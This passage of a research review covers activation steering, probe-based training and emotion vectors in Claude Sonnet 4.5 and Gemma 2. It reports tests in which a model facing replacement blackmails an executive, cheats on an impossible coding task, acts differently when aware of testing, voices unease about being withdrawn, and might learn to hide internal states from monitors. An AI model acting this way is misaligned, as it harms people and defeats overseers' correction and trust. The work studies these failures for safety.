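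An early example of run-time control is RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. They trained a small network to predict, from a model's hidden state s partway through a response, the reward V that the finished response would receive. While the model was writing, they adjusted a control signal u in small steps that raised the predicted reward:

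u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

A small step size α and few steps kept the state close to the original. GPT-4 judged Vicuna 7B's answers better than the preferred answers in a standard dataset 75.6% of the time with this control, and 57.6% without it. But Kong and colleagues changed only the last hidden layer, just before the model computes its token probabilities. Their control signal therefore acts much like an input through the linear system's matrix D, which affects the output directly.

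Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer every layer, treating depth in the network as time. Let δz be the difference between the activations at layer k and a typical set of activations for that layer. For small differences, the next layer is approximately

δz(k+1) ≈ A(k)δz(k) + u(k)

where A(k) describes how a small change at one layer affects the next. The input u(k) can be any vector, so B is the identity matrix and this local model is state controllable in a single step. The difficulty is finding an input that has the desired effect without spoiling the text.

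For this they use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from 1960 that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs. The resulting control law is

u(k) = (target − v(k) · z(k)) K(k)v(k)

The bracket is the error in one feature, such as toxicity, and the matrix K(k) accounts for how later layers will transform the correction. Recomputing A(k) for every text would be slow. But in Gemma 2 2B, the matrices for different texts had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1 in the early and late layers, and less in the middle. The researchers therefore calculated K(k) once and reused it.

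| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, original | 4.16% | 5.14% | 3.26% | 3.72% |
| Toxic continuations, with control | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Truthful and informative score, original | 48.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| Truthful and informative score, with control | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.3 | 84.7 |

These are large effects for a method that involves no training. But steering for truthfulness lowered the 32-billion-weight model's score on a general-knowledge test from 82.8% to 75.4%, and steering against toxicity raised Gemma's perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26. The controller also needs careful tuning and extra memory. Although the local model is fully state controllable, Skifstad and colleagues set a target for only one number per layer, the activation along v(k).

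### Choosing the right direction

Training on outputs only requires people to recognise a good answer, but training on activations also requires a direction that represents the behaviour they want. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model push back more often when a user's plan deserved it. Making the model less sycophantic was evidently not the same as making it disagree usefully, since steering against the sycophancy vector raised the rate of warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. A direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%, though unwarranted pushback also rose, from 1% to 5%.

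The direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one to train on, even when the concept is the right one. In a version of the bird experiment with a fixed image encoder, Fel and colleagues reached about 90% accuracy on the worst combination when they penalised the difference between average activations with and without water, but only about 80% when they penalised the direction of a probe fitted on the same pictures. A probe can use any direction that helps separate the examples, including one along which the activations barely change when the background does.

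A penalty can also discourage a bad state without specifying a good response. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models against harmfulness probes. The models became less harmful but explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were broken text. Adding demonstrations of good refusals to the output loss would be an obvious remedy.

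### Losing an independent check

A measure that developers train on is no longer an independent check on the result. Training can make a model satisfy an internal detector without producing the intended change.

How much accuracy the measure loses depends on the training. In Fel's sycophancy experiment, the original direction still detected sycophancy well after training, though its AUC fell from 98.1 to 93.1, and a newly fitted probe detected it perfectly. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that probes remained useful after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning. A developer can fit a new probe but needs correctly labelled examples, and for a trait like sycophancy those labels come from judging the model's behaviour.

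Developers can also keep one measure out of training and use it as a check. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains with a probe that detects whether a hint in the prompt influenced the model's answer. The researchers separately compare the answers with and without the hint. This comparison uses only outputs, so a behavioural test guards against a misleading internal probe, which reverses the usual arrangement.

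Some researchers think that interpretability tools should not be used in training because they are too valuable as a final test. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts this objection to straightforward versions of the method for language models, but defends research into other versions. The objection is strongest where few good internal measures exist, because a developer who trains on the only reliable honesty probe has no comparable tool left for the audit. The experiments on sycophancy and honesty are a reason to continue the research, since their results would be useful if they held up in stronger models.

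### A probe is another output

In control theory's terms, a linear probe is an output, equivalent to one more row of the matrix C. Training on a probe is therefore still output feedback, but the output now includes the probe's score as well as the text probabilities.

The same is true in the training problem, where the weights are the state. A probe's score on a text is a function of the weights, just as a token probability is, so to a first approximation each new score can reduce the number of unseen directions by at most one. Ye and Cui's flags constrained 16 of 3,072 dimensions per layer, and their position loss would have been the same whatever the other 3,056 contained. Full state feedback would require a target for every weight, as in Perrier's penalty, or for every activation.

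In practice, then, a developer has to choose which outputs to score. The developer does not need to control the whole state, only the parts that will affect behaviour in untested situations, and a few well-chosen readings of the activations might cover those. The bird classifier needed just one, but nobody knows which readings would be enough for a language model. Readings are also less dependable than text, because changing the weights can change what a probe's score means but not what a sentence means to its reader. Someone therefore has to recheck the probe after the weights change.

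## Base and post-trained versions of released models compared

Most of these experiments test one kind of training at a time, often on a small scale. Commercial models' post-training is much larger and combines several methods and many kinds of data. Researchers can study its combined effect by running a released model and its base version on the same text and applying the same probes to both.

This design studies real post-training, but it measures the model only before and after the whole process. If a reading differs between the two versions, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning or some other stage could have caused the difference. The comparison also can't confirm that every stage scored only outputs, although the standard methods do.

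The effects of the training stages may not be separable. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on those documents. Later training can also erase an earlier effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that became less aligned after training on misaligned documents, at least in situations similar to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason, so comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown it.

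### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They first built a probe for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding".

For each emotion word, Claude wrote short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, body language and thoughts. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop.

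The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for each emotion is the average for its own stories minus the average for the stories about all 171 emotions. To remove irrelevant patterns, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and took these directions out of every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

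The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers.

But the readings follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text, whether it belongs to the user, to Claude or to a fictional character, rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe that would track a speaker's underlying emotion throughout a conversation. It did well on held-out examples of the artificial dialogues they had trained it on, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They stress that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

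### Steering with the vectors

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers added the vectors to its activations. In one experiment, Claude repeatedly chose between two of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

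Steering also affected misbehaviour. In a blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a programming task, Claude has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest program could. It can admit that this is impossible or cheat with a shortcut that works only for lists like those in the tests. The researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% the size of a typical activation.

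| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever resort to blackmail.

Steering the model away from "calm" often produced capital letters and interrupted thoughts in its text. When steered towards "desperate" in the programming task, the model cheated, but its written reasoning contained no clear sign of emotion. An internal variable can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone, and checking the text for signs of distress would not have revealed it.

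### A gloomier profile after post-training

The researchers compared the post-trained model with its base model on neutral and emotionally challenging questions. Some of the challenging ones flattered the model, and one asked how it felt that Anthropic might stop offering it. At the last token before the answer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each emotion vector. Together, these similarities form the model's emotion profile.

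The profiles of the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so the base model's readings account for about 69% and 45% (the squared correlations) of the variation in the post-trained model's readings. Much of the profile therefore dates from pretraining, but post-training changed it considerably, especially on challenging prompts.

Readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable and gloomy rose, while those for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic and spiteful fell. Post-training thus reduced high-energy emotions, both pleasant and hostile, and increased subdued, often unhappy ones.

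The answers changed similarly. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base version replied that it was flattered but had flaws. The post-trained version disagreed more bluntly and wrote that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. When asked about being withdrawn from service, the base version answered that it would accept the decision, while the post-trained version wrote of "something unsettling about obsolescence".

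The changes on neutral and challenging prompts had a correlation of 0.90, though they were somewhat larger on the challenging ones. If post-training had added one fixed vector to the activations before every answer, the correlation would have been close to 1. So most of the change was a general shift in tone, and a smaller part was specific to difficult subjects.

Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on broad chat data leaves little or no trace in a model's activations, but they looked at the first few tokens of random web pages. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at the moment before a chat answer. The two findings are compatible if the shift occurs only when the model is about to respond as an assistant.

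Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training pushed the model away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility. If so, the gloom was a side effect of discouraging certain kinds of answer, and training on outputs changed the model's internal profile substantially but in a way nobody chose.

In transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning, the emotion vectors in most cases became active when the emotion was part of the task, such as playing a character, or came from text the model was reading. But the "panicked" vector also became active when a computer interface got stuck, and the "unsettled" vector when the model kept rechecking its own answer. These transcripts show that emotion vectors were active during training, but not that reinforcement learning caused the shift.

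### Why this counts as an activation shift

The researchers applied the same vectors to both versions and assumed that each vector kept its meaning, so their comparison can detect a shift in activations but not a change in the representations themselves. They support this assumption with the similarity of the two versions' profiles and with earlier evidence that Sonnet 4.5's representations were stable across post-training.

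The assumption that the emotion vectors fit both versions of the model is reasonable, but it may not hold equally well for every emotion. Du compared base and post-trained models and found that the truthfulness direction stayed nearly the same while the refusal direction changed. The emotion vectors came from the post-trained Claude, so if post-training changed how the model encodes an emotion, that emotion's vector would fit the base version less well. Some of the apparent change in the emotion's activity could then be a change in encoding.

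A second difficulty is that the readings, like Gemma's emotion scores, may reflect the planned answer. Both versions received the same prompt but were about to give different answers. In a separate test on the post-trained model, readings at the last token before the answer correlated at 0.87 with the average readings during the answer, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

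The base and post-trained versions also differed more in later layers, as expected if the differences reflected the planned answer. Training that changes how an answer begins usually changes the activations near the output, so a change there is weaker evidence of a deeper internal change than the same change in an early layer.

Researchers could separate internal state from planned output by showing the base and post-trained versions an upsetting message, then having both copy out the same neutral sentence. Because both would produce the same words, any remaining difference in their internal readings would be harder to attribute to planned output.

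It is also unclear how much the shift affects behaviour. The steering experiments show that emotion vectors can change the model's behaviour, but the researchers chose which vectors to add and at what strength. To test the effect of post-training, they would have to patch activations between the base and post-trained versions, as Yang and colleagues did for DPO.

### Emotion geometry in Gemma 2

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, looked for changes in the encoding itself. He compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 at three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion weights). Claude wrote 205,200 stories about the same 171 emotions, and Hollowell used them to build a separate set of vectors for each of the six models instead of transferring one set between them.

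Hollowell then measured how the vectors relate to each other. In all six models, the direction along which the vectors vary most roughly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and the second direction separates intense emotions from quiet ones. Psychologists often describe human emotions with the same two dimensions, valence and arousal. For 45 of the emotions, he could compare each vector's position along these directions with people's ratings.

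Before collecting the data, he set a floor for each measure, the smallest change he would count as an effect of tuning. At the layer he had chosen, two-thirds of the way through each model, every registered measure changed by less than its floor. The table shows four of these measures.

| Measure, base → tuned | 2 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.711 → 0.764 | 0.715 → 0.777 | 0.720 → 0.772 | 0.15 |
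| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.499 → 0.363 | 0.577 → 0.554 | 0.668 → 0.578 | 0.15 |
| Variation along the first direction | 31.62% → 31.89% | 29.85% → 29.16% | 26.73% → 27.27% | 1 point |
| Variation along the second direction | 12.75% → 12.66% | 13.93% → 13.57% | 13.38% → 12.85% | 1 point |

Differences within the floor can still reflect real changes. The valence correlation rose and the arousal correlation fell at every size, and the fall in the smallest model almost reached the floor. Hollowell had predicted that the arousal correlation would rise. The small drop in variation along the second direction was statistically significant when he combined the three sizes. The floor for correlations is also quite high, because it treats the base and tuned results as independent even though both use the same 45 emotions.

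Old probes could fail even if the geometry were perfectly stable, because these measures, like persistent homology, would not detect a rotation of all the vectors together. Hollowell found that a linear map could translate between any two of the six models. He fitted each map on four-fifths of the emotions and tested it on the rest. It typically placed a held-out emotion closer to that emotion's own vector in the other model than to any of the other 170. This shows that the models organise emotions in similar ways, but old probes might still fail because the map may include a rotation.

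Some of the geometry also exists before a model does any computation. Hollowell built a version of the vectors from the models' token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that first represent each token. The main direction of these vectors correlated at about 0.5 with human valence ratings, and linear maps worked as well between them as between the originals. Part of the stability may therefore reflect which words appear in stories about each emotion, in which case that part would survive almost any fine-tuning.

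Two of his other results resemble those from Claude. The base and tuned models had largely similar activation profiles on neutral conversations, and the changes in geometry grew towards the later layers, although in the largest model this trend depended on the final layer. Tuning also moved some emotions' vectors much more than others. This is a change in how the model encodes an emotion, whereas Claude's increase in brooding is a change in how active a fixed vector is, so the two can't be compared directly.

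The two studies make it plausible that post-training mostly changes how active emotion concepts are and leaves their overall organisation intact, but neither confirms the other because they measured different quantities in different model families. Applying one fixed set of vectors to Hollowell's base and tuned models, alongside the new vectors, would show whether the old probes still represented the same concepts after post-training.

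### Could training teach a model to hide emotions?

Like Soligo and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to conceal them instead of reducing their internal representations. If the reward falls whenever an answer sounds angry, training could make the anger vector less active, or it could only weaken its effect on word choice. Either change would produce calm answers and earn the same reward.

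They also fear that a model that learns to conceal emotions could become secretive or dishonest in other ways, much as training on insecure code led to misalignment on unrelated subjects.

Concealment is still a hypothesis. In the one direct test so far, the DPO experiment on Gemma, negative emotions fell inside the model as well as in its text. The examples from Claude don't point to concealment either, because the internal readings and the tone of the answers changed together. This is only mildly reassuring, since those readings partly reflect the planned answer and would be expected to match it.

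Two findings make concealment more plausible. When the researchers steered the model towards desperation, it cheated without sounding desperate, so a model can produce calm text while an emotion vector is active. But steering imposed that state from outside, and training might never produce it. The researchers also found a representation of "deflected emotion", their term for what is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. The model therefore already has a concept of hiding an emotion, and the work on emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning often draws on existing concepts.

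Suppressing the internal representations could also do harm. A model with no active representation of fear or anger might fail to recognise a situation that calls for concern. Steering Claude away from happy, loving or calm made it less sycophantic but harsher, while steering towards them made it more sycophantic. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with the "loving" vector added it called the paintings a gift.

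Sofroniew and colleagues therefore suggest aiming for a balance, such as a model that disagrees honestly but warmly. They would rather choose pretraining text that shows healthy ways of handling emotion than penalise emotional language afterwards. They also propose monitoring the vectors while the model is in use, so that a surge of desperation could prompt a closer look at what the model is doing. They have not yet tested any of these proposals, and they say they are highly uncertain about the best approach.

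### How far alignment training carries over

The case for monitoring activations has become stronger as models have improved. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that a model's answers and written reasoning will reveal less about its problems, because models do more of their computation without putting it into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

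Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the assessment of a team with access to Anthropic's models rather than the result of a single experiment, but it fits other evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on dilemmas resembling the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI likewise found that training a model on aligned rather than misaligned documents made no substantial difference to its scores on realistic chat and agent tests.

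The consistent shift in Claude's emotion profile does not rule out poor generalisation. The neutral and challenging prompts were all simple messages to a chat assistant, so the 0.90 correlation shows consistency across subjects within one setting, but does not show that the same shift occurs when Claude spends hours on a programming task or controls a computer. A general change of tone may also spread more easily than a specific rule of conduct, because almost every training example can reinforce a tone, while a rule such as never using private information as leverage applies to only a few.
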